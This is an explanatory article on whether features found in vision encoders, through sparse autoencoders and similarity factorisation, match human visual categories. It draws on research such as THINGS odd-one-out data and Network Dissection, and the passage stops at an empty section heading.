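# Testing whether features in vision encoders match human visual categories

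## What is a feature in a vision encoder, and when does it match a human category?

A vision encoder, such as the widely used CLIP or DINOv2, is a neural network that turns an image into vectors. These are lists of numbers that other systems use to classify the image, search for it or describe it in words. Nobody designs the individual numbers to mean anything, so researchers have to work out afterwards what the encoder represents. One popular method is to learn a dictionary, a large set of directions from which a few can be added together to approximate any vector the encoder produces. A feature is one of these directions, together with how strongly each image activates it. A person or program, called the labeler, then names the feature by looking at the images that activate it most. For example, if the images show a pond, a river and a swimming pool, the labeler might name the feature "water".

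That name is a guess about thousands of images the labeler never looked at. To check it, researchers compare the feature with people's judgments about which pictures to call water, how good an example each one is, and which ones are alike. A feature can match people on one of these judgments but not on another.

### What the encoder puts out

Most current encoders are vision transformers, a design from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020). The network cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into $N = HW/P^2$ square patches, each $P$ pixels on a side. A 224-pixel square image with 16-pixel patches gives 196 patches. The network turns each patch into a vector (768 numbers in the base model, 1,024 in the large one) and adds a code for the patch's position. In every layer, each patch's vector can take in information from all the others. The output vector for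 a patch, called the patch token, therefore represents the patch in its surroundings, so a brown patch on a dog and a brown patch on a sofa can get different vectors.

The encoder also produces one vector for the whole image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues add a class token, a learned vector that doesn't correspond to any patch, to the sequence and use its final state as the image vector. The SigLIP 2 encoder instead pools the patch vectors into one using learned weights.

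Researchers can train a dictionary on either kind of vector. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) used patches, so they needed a rule for how active a feature is on a whole image. They took the feature's highest value among the image's patches. Under this rule, a "water" feature can be as active on a street scene with a puddle in one corner as on a photograph of the sea.

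### How training lets human categories in

In supervised training, the network learns from images labelled with a fixed list of human categories. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained networks on labelled collections ranging from 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet) to 303 million in 18,000 classes.

To build CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images with accompanying text and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). For each batch of $N$ pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers it for the $N^2 - N$ false ones. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) Their batches held 32,768 pairs, so each step contrasts the true pairs with over a billion false ones. SigLIP learns to classify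 each pairing separately as a match or a mismatch.

The DINO family trains on images alone, without labels or captions. A student network receives a small crop of an image and learns to match the vector that a teacher network produces for the full image. The teacher is a slow-moving average of the student. The student also learns to predict the teacher's vectors for patches hidden from it. DINOv2 has 1.1 billion parameters, and DINOv3 has 6.7 billion. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, drew the newer model's training images from a pool of about 17 billion on Instagram.

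Human categories reach CLIP through words, but they can also reach DINO through the choice of training images. Siméoni and colleagues selected part of their data for its resemblance to existing research datasets, and a tenth of the training batches came from ImageNet alone, which people had assembled category by category. The network never sees the labels, but the images still reflect what people thought worth photographing. Some newer encoders also mix the two kinds of training. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) combines the image-text loss with captioning and adds DINO-style losses for the last fifth of training. A difference between the successors of CLIP and DINOv2 is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of language than a difference between the original two.

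### Why neurons are hard to read

Reading individual neurons, the entries in a layer, is simpler than using a dictionary, but it works only for some neurons. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To look for a property these share, they generated images that strongly activate the neuron. The images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common factor. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things, as this one does, is called polysemantic, and one that responds to a single thing is called monosemantic.

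According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more features than it has neurons. It can do so because, although a space of $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Since these directions overlap slightly, when one feature is active, others look slightly active too, which is called interference.

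Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect on purpose by training a tiny network to squeeze five features of differing importance into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, spread like the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 also shows up at about 0.31 along each neighbour. A threshold can filter that out as long as the neighbours are usually inactive. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) states more generally that, in the same kind of network, features can stay at right angles until their number exceeds the network's width, after which they have to overlap.

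Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition can occur in toy networks, but they thought it very unclear which of their findings apply to real networks.

### How a dictionary takes a vector apart

If an encoder packs its features this way, someone has to unpack them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to do so from the encoder's vectors, while the encoder itself stays fixed. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) writes it out for vision models:

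$$z = \text{TopK}(\text{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e)), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d$$

Here $x$ is the encoder's vector, with $d$ entries, and $z$ lists the activations of $m$ features, where $m$ is much larger than $d$. The columns of $W_d$ are the dictionary's directions, and $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets. ReLU sets negative values to zero. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, a rule that goes back to *k-Sparse Autoencoders* by Makhzani and Frey (2013). Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$.

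Other SAEs replace TopK with a penalty on the sum of the activations. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) did this for patches from CLIP and DINOv2 in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, with 24,576 features per dictionary. The penalty pulls every activation toward zero, including those that should be large, which *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives as one reason to prefer TopK.

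For example, suppose a vision encoder gives two numbers per image, and an SAE's dictionary has four directions: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The SAE has no offsets, its encoder uses the same four directions, and $k = 1$. For one image, the vision encoder outputs $x$ = (3, 4.5).

1. The products of $x$ with the four directions are 3, 4.5, 5.4 and −0.3.
2. ReLU turns −0.3 into 0.
3. TopK keeps 5.4 and drops the rest.
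4. The decoder rebuilds 5.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.24, 4.32).

The squared error is 0.24² + 0.18² = 0.09 and the squared length of $x$ is 29.25, so one feature accounts for 99.7% of the squared length.

Non-negative matrix factorisation finds a dictionary without training a network of this kind. It stacks the activations of many images into a matrix $A$, one row per image, and looks for two matrices with no negative entries, $Z$ (strengths) and $D$ (directions), that minimise $\|A - ZD^\top\|$. Parts can then add up but never cancel. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, used this method in experiments where people judged features against neurons. They chose it because the layers they studied have no negative activations, while an SAE may learn directions that cannot occur there, and because they considered factorisation more stable. The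 method requires non-negative activations, which is partly why they worked with older convolutional networks rather than transformers.

### Why a good dictionary need not contain human concepts

Reading a dictionary as a list of concepts requires one more assumption, the linear representation hypothesis. In the version that Chiaburu and colleagues adopt, an encoder's vectors are sums over a large set of nearly orthogonal directions, and each direction matches a concept people can understand. SAE training promotes only the first of these properties. It usually encourages having more directions than dimensions, keeping them nearly orthogonal, and having few active at a time, which Chiaburu and colleagues call "at most necessary but not sufficient".

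For example, the toy vector (3, 4.5) equals both 3 × (1, 0) + 4.5 × (0, 1) and 5.4 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.3 × (−0.8, 0.6). The directions in each pair are perpendicular, and both descriptions use two features and leave no error. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) stood for "furry" and "outdoors", the other pair would be two unnamed blends of them, and the training loss could not separate the two descriptions on this image. Over many images, sparsity does narrow the choice, since some dictionaries need fewer active features than others. But the loss has no term for human concepts, so sparsity favors whichever dictionary needs the fewest active features for this encoder on these images.

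An economical set of features can differ from human concepts in several ways. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, list three that other researchers had documented. Things that usually occur together can merge into one feature. One concept can split over several features, so that "striped belly" becomes a feature for stripes and another for bellies. And a general feature can fail to activate on cases that have their own specialised feature, so an "animal" feature might not activate on dogs because a "dog" feature does.

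The concepts an SAE finds also depend on its design. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, showed that each type of SAE finds only concepts arranged the way its encoder assumes. TopK, for instance, uses the same number of features for a blank wall as for a crowded market. Some concepts may not be single directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that a language model represents colours on a curved surface. Several features then each cover part of the surface, and a labeler who inspects only one can give it a spurious meaning. Such a surface can also be divided in many ways, which may be one reason dictionaries differ between training runs.

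Chiaburu and colleagues tested 27 combinations of SAE type, encoder and image collection. The SAEs recovered between 89% and 99% of the variance in the encoder's vectors. But when a language model predicted each feature's activations from a verbal description of the feature, the average correlation with the true activations was between 0.02 and 0.43, depending on the combination.

A feature without a human name can still be meaningful. Olah and colleagues found neurons that no one had thought to look for, which respond to fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other, apparently a cue for the edge of an object against a blurred background. Elhage and colleagues chose not to define features as things humans understand because that would exclude features like these.

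### Four senses of "match"

Suppose a labeler has named a feature "animal". The name could be right in any of four senses:

1. **Same items.** The feature is active on the images people call animals and silent on the rest. Klotz and colleagues count any activation above zero as active and compute an F1 score, which is high only if the feature catches most animals and seldom fires on anything else.
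2. **Same order.** Among animals, it is stronger on those that people rate as more typical: a dog, say, over a jellyfish.
3. **Same similarities.** The similarities it helps to produce agree with human ones. In an odd-one-out task, a person or model sees three images and picks the one least like the other two.
4. **Causal role.** Putting an animal into the image raises the feature, and raising the feature inside the model pushes the model's output toward "animal".

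Each of these kinds of match can hold without the others. Suppose that in a photo collection all the animals, and nothing else, appear against blurred backgrounds, as they do in much wildlife photography. A feature for background blur would fire on all the animals and only on them, so it would match the category perfectly on items. But its strength would depend on the camera lens, so it would fire more strongly on a close-up of a spider than on a dog. Among a dog, a cat and a spider, its activations may make the dog the odd one out, where people would pick the spider. The feature would also stop firing if the dog were pasted into a sharp street scene.

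Another example is a feature for fluffy texture. It ranks a dog above a robin, a robin above a lizard and a lizard above a jellyfish, and people's ratings of how typical each animal is could easily follow the same order. But it also fires on bath towels, and its activation for the dog is closer to its activation for a towel than to its activation for the lizard. If no later part of the model uses the feature to decide what is an animal, deleting it does not change that decision.

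Similarities between pictures depend on the whole set of features, so they are weak evidence about any single feature. Suppose features A and B describe every picture, with animals at (1, 0) and vehicles at (0, 1). The dot product of two animals is 1 and that of an animal and a vehicle is 0, so among two animals and a truck, the truck is the odd one out, as people would also judge. Rotating all the vectors by 45 degrees puts animals at (0.71, 0.71) and vehicles at (−0.71, 0.71) but leaves every dot product unchanged. (An SAE would not allow the negative value, but an encoder's own directions do.) Feature B now has the same value for every picture, so it can't help distinguish animals from vehicles. A labeler who happens to see only a few animal pictures would still name it "animal". Siméoni and colleagues use this freedom late in DINOv3's training, with a loss that keeps the dot products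 between patch vectors close to those from an earlier version of the network while letting the vectors themselves change.

A feature's causal role alone doesn't show that it matches the human category "animal". Suppose a feature detects muzzles. Its activation rises when a dog is added to a picture of an empty lawn, and raising it artificially makes a classifier that reads the encoder more likely to answer "animal". But the feature doesn't respond to birds, fish or insects, and its activation increases with the size of the muzzle in the image. Judged by this feature alone, a bird is more like a truck than a dog.

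Researchers can test a feature's causal role by changing the image or by changing the feature itself. Klotz and colleagues build pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one, and check whether the expected features change. Stevens and colleagues instead encode a patch vector with the SAE and set aside the part it fails to reconstruct. They then alter one feature, decode, add the set-aside part back, and compare the model's outputs before and after.

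### Labeler projection

The labeler in the blur example correctly saw animals in every picture, but the label was still wrong about the feature. This is labeler projection, where a label expresses the labeler's own concept rather than what the feature tracks over its whole range.

Mislabeling a feature differs from polysemanticity. A labeler can correctly describe a polysemantic feature, for example as "cat faces and car fronts", and can misname a feature that responds to only one thing, as happens with the blur feature.

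Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature that responds to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the paving of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. They then searched DINOv2's dictionary for a counterpart and found a feature that activates on the Brazilian pictures. If they had stopped there, they would have imposed their own category, "Brazil", on the DINOv2 feature. But they also checked the ImageNet images that activate it most, and these showed lamps.

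Olah and colleagues tested a set of neurons they call curve detectors much more thoroughly. Images that only moderately activate these neurons show imperfect curves, or curves at slightly the wrong angle. As an image rotates, one neuron's activation falls while that of the neuron for the next orientation rises. Later neurons that take input from the curve detectors respond to circles and spirals. Even so, Olah and colleagues could not rule out that some rare second kind of image also activates the curve detectors.

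## Do models and people sort objects by the same dimensions?

Researchers can start with people's similarity judgments instead of naming a model's features one by one. They collect judgments about many objects and work out which properties best explain them. They then repeat the process for a network, using the same objects and method, and check which of its properties correspond to the human ones.

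### The odd-one-out data

The human judgments come from THINGS, a database of 26,107 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object that have names in American English. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*, released 4.70 million odd-one-out judgments by 12,340 people. In each trial, a person saw three photographs without labels and picked the one least like the other two.

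Nobody told the participants which property to use, so the third object set the context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019), which reported the first 1.45 million judgments, explains this with a tomato. People might pair it with milk if the third object is a table, since both are food. If the third object is wine, they might pair the milk with the wine instead. With a lipstick and a rock, the tomato could go with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because people can throw both.

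The 1,854 objects form 1.06 billion possible triplets, so even 4.70 million judgments cover less than half a percent of them. Predicting the rest requires a model of how people choose.

### From choices to dimensions

Zheng and colleagues called their model SPoSE, for sparse positive similarity embedding. It gives each object $i$ a list of numbers $x_{if}$, one for each dimension $f$, none of them negative. The similarity $S_{ij}$ of two objects is the dot product of their lists. The probability that a person keeps $i$ and $j$ together, which makes $k$ the odd one out, is

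$$P(k \text{ is odd}) = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}, \qquad S_{ij} = \sum_f x_{if}\,x_{jf}$$

For example, suppose there are three dimensions, "food", "red" and "packaged". A tomato has the values (2, 1, 0), a carton of milk (1, 0, 0.5) and a lipstick (0, 1, 1).

1. The similarities are 2.0 for tomato and milk, 1.0 for tomato and lipstick, and 0.5 for milk and lipstick.
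2. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.65, which add up to 11.76.
3. Dividing each by the total gives 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14.

The model therefore predicts that 63% of answers will be the lipstick, 23% the milk and 14% the tomato.

In practice, the values are unknown and the choices are known. The fitting procedure starts from random values and adjusts them to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on the sum of all the values:

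$$\min_{X \ge 0} \; -\sum_{t} \log P(\text{choice on trial } t) \; + \; \lambda \sum_{i,f} x_{if}$$

The penalty pushes most values to zero, so each object has only a few properties. Zheng and colleagues chose the penalty's strength, $\lambda$, by checking predictions on triplets not used in the fitting.

The choices alone could not determine the dimensions, because infinitely many sets of dimensions would predict the same choices. The predictions depend only on dot products, which stay the same under rotation. The ban on negative values rules out most rotations, and the penalty favours those that describe each object with few dimensions. Assuming that few dimensions apply to each object is reasonable, since a hammer, for example, is neither edible nor alive. But the human dimensions, like an SAE's features, look tidy partly because of constraints that the researchers chose.

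Zheng and colleagues started with 90 dimensions and kept 49, discarding those that had shrunk close to zero. The median object had non-zero values on 14 of them. Some dimensions represented categories, such as animals or food, and others represented visual or material properties, such as being colourful or made of metal. Eleven further runs from different random starting points produced between 47 and 50 dimensions. On average, two runs shared about 39 dimensions that correlated at 0.8 or more, so roughly a fifth of the dimensions in one run had no close counterpart in the other.

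Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022), in *VICE*, tried to make the dimensions more stable. SPoSE's penalty shrinks large values along with small ones, a problem it shares with SAEs that penalise the sum of the activations. In SPoSE's most important dimensions, they found many values at zero and the rest spread widely. VICE therefore assumes that each value comes either from a narrow distribution around zero or from a wide one, which separates whether a dimension applies to an object from how strongly it applies. The method also estimates how uncertain each value is, and drops any dimension on which five or fewer objects are confidently above zero. It predicted human choices at least as well as SPoSE, and its dimensions recurred more consistently from run to run.

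### How well any model could do

People disagree about many triplets, so no model can predict every answer. To find the limit, Zheng and colleagues collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 new triplets. After they removed careless responses, 614 triplets still had at least 20 answers. The best strategy is to always predict the majority answer. If 14 of 20 people pick the lipstick, this strategy is right 70% of the time. Averaged over the triplets, it was right 67.3% of the time, which is the noise ceiling. SPoSE reached 63.7%, and guessing would reach 33.3%.

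Hebart and colleagues found similar ceilings of 67.7% and 68.7% in two newer test sets. They also showed some people the same triplet again after 16 to 20 others, and these people repeated their answer 86.3% of the time. Some may have remembered their first answer, so this figure probably overstates their consistency. Still, the gap between it and the ceilings suggests that much of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people and not from carelessness. *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* reports that most participants agreed substantially about which objects were alike, but one said they had arranged them by shape instead of by category. That person's judgments matched simple models of image features more closely than they matched the other participants' judgments. SPoSE and VICE extract dimensions from many people's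 pooled judgments, so no individual necessarily uses exactly those dimensions.

The same model can look close to human or far from it, depending on the choice of ceiling. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) uses a between-person ceiling of 67.2%, while *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) lists a within-person (test-retest) ceiling of 86.3%. A model that predicted 60% of individual answers would be 79% of the way from chance to the between-person ceiling but only halfway to the within-person one. *More Accurate, Less Human* also scores models differently, comparing a model's answer with the most common human answer, so a model that always gave the majority answer would score 100%.

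### Thirty-five dimensions or sixty-six

When Hebart and colleagues refitted SPoSE to all 4.70 million judgments, they got 66 dimensions instead of 49. Some of the new dimensions came from splitting old ones, such as "plant-related" from "green" and "dessert" from food. Predictions of individual choices did not improve: accuracy was 64.1%, against 64.6% for the older embedding on its own test set. The larger embedding was better at the finer task of predicting which members of a single category people find alike, with improvements on seven of eight existing sets of ratings.

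*Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reached almost the same accuracy with about half as many dimensions. Its method first reduces the judgments to one number per pair of objects. If a pair appeared in $m$ triplets and people kept it together in $c$ of them, its similarity is $(c+1)/(m+2)$. A pair appears in about eight triplets on average, and if people kept it together in six of eight, its similarity would be 0.7.

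A form of non-negative matrix factorisation then finds a table $W$, with a row per object and a column per dimension, such that $WW^\top$ approximates these similarities. Mahner and colleagues hid some of the similarities and chose the number of columns that best predicted them, which was 35. With 35 dimensions, the method predicted 63.97% of held-out choices, against 64.12% for the published 66-dimensional SPoSE embedding. Its similarities correlated at 0.90 with separate human judgments about 48 other objects, as did those of the original SPoSE.

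Human behaviour therefore doesn't fix the number of dimensions. A network's "dessert" dimension may lack a human counterpart because the chosen human embedding merges desserts with other food. Keeping every dimension that looks meaningful isn't safe either. Mahner and colleagues warn that when a factorisation has more dimensions than the data support, the extra ones can look coherent even though they only fit noise.

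People's similarity judgments also change with context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) reports that Tversky (1977) found these judgments to be asymmetric: people can judge A to be more similar to B than B is to A. A dot product cannot express this because it is the same in both directions. Nosofsky (1986) found that distances in a fixed space can still fit human judgments very well if the weights of its dimensions change with context.

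### Comparing whole sets of similarities

Researchers usually compare a network with people using representational similarity analysis. They compute the similarity of every pair of objects twice, once from human judgments and once from the network's vectors, and then correlate the two lists. For 1,854 objects, each list has about 1.7 million entries. The method is a convenient measure of similarity alignment because it works for any two systems, however many features they have, but it doesn't identify the dimensions behind the similarities.

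The correlation doesn't show why the lists agree, though. In an example from Mahner and colleagues, a network places a dog closer to a cow than to a car, and the cause could be animacy, naturalness, size or shape.

Suppose a person judges similarity only by whether things are alive, and a network has a single feature, for fur. The objects are a dog, a cow, a car and a kettle. Both the person and the network give the dog and the cow a similarity of 1 and every other pair a similarity of 0, so the correlation is 1. If we add a frog and a pair of furry slippers, the person groups the frog with the dog and the cow, while the network groups the slippers with them, and the correlation over all 15 pairs falls to 0.17. The network hasn't changed, but in the first set the living things were also the only furry ones, so the correlation couldn't show which of the two features the network used.

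A broad collection such as THINGS avoids many coincidences of this kind. But even a perfect correlation over every possible picture would not show that individual features match, because a rotation can change the features without changing any similarity, as in the earlier example of animals and vehicles.

A low score can also mislead, because a property that accounts for little of the overall similarity has little effect on the correlation. A network could have an excellent "red" feature and still score poorly on overall similarity. Mahner and colleagues demonstrated the problem in simulations. They built similarities from known properties, added noise, and tried to detect each property in two ways, by correlating it with the full set of similarities and by first factorising the similarities and testing the best-fitting dimension. The second method detected properties at noise levels where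 the first missed them, and its advantage was largest for properties that contributed little.

### Seventy dimensions from one network

*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) investigates what produces such a score by treating a network like a participant in the odd-one-out experiment. It uses VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier from 2014 that neuroscientists often compare with human vision.

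Researchers showed 24,102 THINGS photographs, 13 for each object, to VGG-16 and recorded the 4,096 activations in its second-to-last layer. For each of 20 million triplets of images, they computed the dot product of the activations for each pair and counted the image outside the most similar pair as the odd one out. They then fitted VICE separately to these simulated choices and to the 4.7 million human ones. Both fits started with 150 dimensions and ended with 70 for VGG-16 and 68 for people.

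The 70 dimensions summarize VGG-16's original activations fairly completely, accounting for 84% of the variance in the similarities between them. The human dimensions account for 91% of the variance that isn't due to noise.

The human and network similarities correlated at 0.55, so each accounts for about 30% of the variance in the other. Mahner and colleagues then matched each human dimension to the most similar VGG-16 dimension. The best pairs correlated at up to 0.80, and the fit declined gradually across the rest. When they added VGG-16's dimensions one at a time, starting with the best matches, they needed 40 to reach 95% of the explained variance in the human similarities. The moderate overall agreement is therefore spread over many partial matches.

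Two expert raters then labeled each dimension visual, semantic, mixed or unclear, without knowing whether it came from people or a network. They agreed 82% of the time, and a third rater decided the remaining cases. Most human dimensions were semantic, such as "food-related". VGG-16 had a much larger share of visual dimensions, such as "round" or "green", and of mixed ones, such as "green and organic". The raters found few dimensions unclear in either set, about 7% for people and 9% for the network. But the unclear dimensions accounted for 8.0% of the variance in the network's embedding, compared with 3.8% for people.

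The raters might have been biased, so Mahner and colleagues also tried to predict each dimension from word vectors learned only from text. A semantic dimension should be easier to predict this way than a visual one. The predictions separated the two kinds, with a balanced accuracy of up to 90% for the human dimensions. But the check is less informative about the size of the gap between people and networks. In the main text they take it to confirm the network's visual bias, while in the supplement they report "a very similar semantic bias across humans and neural networks" on this measure.

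The wording of the task seems to matter little. The human participants were told to focus on the object, whereas a network processes the whole image. Mahner and colleagues repeated 300 triplets with two groups of people, one focusing on the object and the other on the whole image. The two groups agreed with each other about as well as the object group agreed with itself.

### An "animal" dimension that includes cages

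Many of VGG-16's dimensions had a plausible human name, and Mahner and colleagues first tested these names with the usual tools for interpreting networks. These tests required a value on each dimension for any new image, so they used linear regression to predict the values from the network's activations. The regressions explained more than 75% of the variance for every dimension and more than 85% for most.

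They then ran three tests, and the results supported the dimensions' names. First, they used heatmaps to find the image regions that raised a dimension's value, and these regions fitted its name. Second, they set an image generator to produce pictures with the highest possible value on a dimension, and these pictures also fitted. Third, they edited photographs by turning a white toilet black, making a set of bottles more curved, and changing the background around a manhole. The dimensions that should have risen or fallen mostly did.

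The direct comparison with people gave a different result. One VGG-16 dimension correlated highly with the human "animal" dimension, and the images that scored highest on both were animals. Mahner and colleagues then looked for images on which the two dimensions disagreed. Some animals scored high on the human dimension and very low on VGG-16's. VGG-16's dimension was also strong for cages, mesh and natural objects that were not animals. People could have grouped cages with animals too, since the two often appear together, but the human dimension was limited to animals.

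A high correlation still allows many such errors. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 pictures show animals, and a dimension is fully active on 120 of them and inactive on the other 30. Suppose it is also fully active on 30 pictures of cages and mesh. Its correlation with a perfect animal detector would be 0.76, close to the best values that Mahner and colleagues found. Yet it would miss one in five animal pictures, and one in five of the pictures that activate it would show no animal.

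The three earlier tests were poorly suited to finding this. A heatmap shows which part of a picture matters, but only for the pictures someone decides to inspect. An image generator that maximises a dimension produces images at the top of its range, where animals and the label agree. Editing one property of a picture shows that the property has an effect, but not that it is the only one that does. The people who named the dimensions also saw some lower-scoring images, in a grid of 30 that went down to the 32nd percentile. But someone looking for what the pictures in a grid have in common is unlikely to notice which animals are missing, so labeler projection can survive a careful procedure.

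As with "animal", the human and VGG-16 dimensions that seemed to represent stringy things differed. The human dimension included only string-like objects, while VGG-16's also included objects that were not string-like, perhaps because it responds to thin, curved shapes.

The network could also make the same choice as people for different reasons. To measure how much a dimension contributes to a choice, Mahner and colleagues deleted it and recomputed the probabilities. Deleting "red" from the tomato example lowers the similarity of the tomato and the lipstick from 1 to 0 and raises the probability that the lipstick is the odd one out from 0.63 to 0.74. The researchers did this for 10 million triplets and noted the most influential dimension in each. For people it was usually semantic, and for VGG-16 it was more often visual or mixed, including on many triplets where both picked the same object.

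These dimensions come from simulated choices of which two of three images are most alike, not from an SAE. They therefore capture little of anything in the network that rarely affects those choices. There are also only 70 of them, while an SAE may have tens of thousands of features, some of which could be much more specific than "animal". So the result shows that a well-tested label can fail, but not how often labels fail for SAE features.

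VGG-16 is also an old network, a convolutional classifier that learned from a fixed list of classes, while most current systems use transformers. Mahner and colleagues repeated the blind ratings with four other networks, including CLIP. All of them had a larger share of visual and mixed dimensions than people did. The bias was smaller in CLIP, which suggests that training on captions, or on larger and more varied data, brings a network closer to people but doesn't remove the difference. They compared single dimensions image by image only for VGG-16, so we don't know whether CLIP's "animal" dimension would include cages.

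### Newer and larger comparisons

Du and colleagues ran the task on models that can answer the question directly. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they analysed 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments for the same 1,854 objects from people, ChatGPT-3.5 and the multimodal Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. SPoSE gave 66 dimensions for each. The models' dimensions were easy to interpret, with examples such as "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern", and their embeddings aligned strongly with the human one. This looks better than VGG-16's result, but the study compared the models' answers with people's, and a model can answer as people do without having a single internal feature for "animal-related". Both models are also several generations old.

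Researchers have also begun to train models on the human dimensions. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) uses SPoSE dimensions to align multimodal language models with human judgments. Finding these dimensions in a model trained on them is not independent evidence that the model came to sort objects as people do.

In the broadest follow-up on vision encoders, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 vision models, including 51 transformers and several versions of CLIP, on 22,248 THINGS photographs. For each model, they computed the similarities between all the images and factorised them directly into 50 non-negative dimensions, without simulating choices. To measure how universal each dimension was, they matched it one-to-one with a dimension in every other model, averaged how closely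 the pairs agreed, and corrected for chance. A score of 1 would mean that all the models share the dimension exactly. The highest score was 0.54, while repeated runs on a single model typically agreed at 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions differed noticeably between models.

Crowd workers looked at the 64 top images for each of 1,059 dimensions and judged whether the images shared a concept, an appearance, both or neither. Among the least universal dimensions, those shared by the fewest networks, 78% had no pattern the workers could recognise. Among the most universal, only 4% had no recognisable pattern, and 80% involved a shared concept. This weakens the earlier impression that networks' dimensions are mainly visual, because the dimensions that many networks share are largely conceptual.

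VGG-16's "animal" dimension would also have looked fine if judged only by its top images. Mahner and colleagues had 12 photographs of each kind of object, so they could use all the images to check whether a dimension responds similarly to photographs of the same kind, such as dogs. In the most universal tenth of the dimensions, about 78% of the variance was between kinds of object, whereas in the least universal tenth, 71% was between photographs of the same kind. But a dimension that was equally active on all dogs and all cages would also do well on this measure, so a good score shows that a dimension responds consistently to each kind of object, but not that the kinds it groups together form a human category.

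On the human odd-one-out data, the more universal half of each model's dimensions predicted 42% of choices on average, and the less universal half 37%. The difference is reliable, but both figures are much nearer to chance, at 33%, than to the ceiling of about 67%. Each prediction used only half of a model's dimensions, and nobody had adjusted their weights to fit people. (Whether models that agree better with human similarity judgments also have features that are easier to read is a separate question, for a later section.)

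Dimensions with no recognisable pattern matter too much for a labeler to ignore. Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time and measured how much worse the rest reproduced the model's similarities. The loss was almost unrelated to how universal the dimension was across models. Dimensions peculiar to one model, most of which people could not interpret, contributed as much to how that model groups images as those people could name.

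## Do features pick out the attributes and objects that people annotate?

In many image collections, people have annotated what each picture shows, such as a bird with a striped breast or a street with a car. Researchers can compare a feature with these annotations on every picture, including those that activate it weakly or not at all. Such a comparison could reveal the flaws in a dimension like VGG-16's "animal", which misses some animals and includes cages. But it covers only the concepts on the annotators' list, and it treats their annotations as always correct.

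### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used this approach to name the units of convolutional networks. (A unit is a neuron that the network applies at every position in the image, which gives a map of where it is active.) They merged five annotated collections into one, which they named Broden. It has labels for 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, so the method tests where a unit responds as well as which pictures it responds to. It has four steps:

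1. Find the activation that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the collection.
2. Enlarge the unit's map to the size of the picture and mark the pixels above that threshold.
3. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept, and divide by the number that are either. The result is the intersection over union, or IoU.
4. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, if that is above 0.04.

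The threshold of 0.04 is low, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their area. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of units that passed but not the ranking of the networks. They also asked raters to check names for the units that people could interpret. In the last convolutional layer of a network trained to recognise places, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names, compared with 91% of names written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37%, compared with 82%, because Broden had too few labels for simple colours and textures.

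Bau and colleagues also tested whether individual units match concepts better than random directions in the same layer do. When they applied a random rotation to the 256 units of one layer, the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, even though a network can compute exactly the same outputs from the rotated layer. Rotation doesn't affect the similarities between activation vectors, so comparing those similarities would not have revealed any difference.

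The method's main limit is its fixed vocabulary. If a unit responds to something recognisable that Broden has no label for, the unit either gets a low score or is given the label of something related. For example, people described one unit as a window detector, but the method labelled it "chequered". Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, add that the method covers only neurons and treats agreement with listed concepts as the same as being understandable.

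### From activations to a matching score

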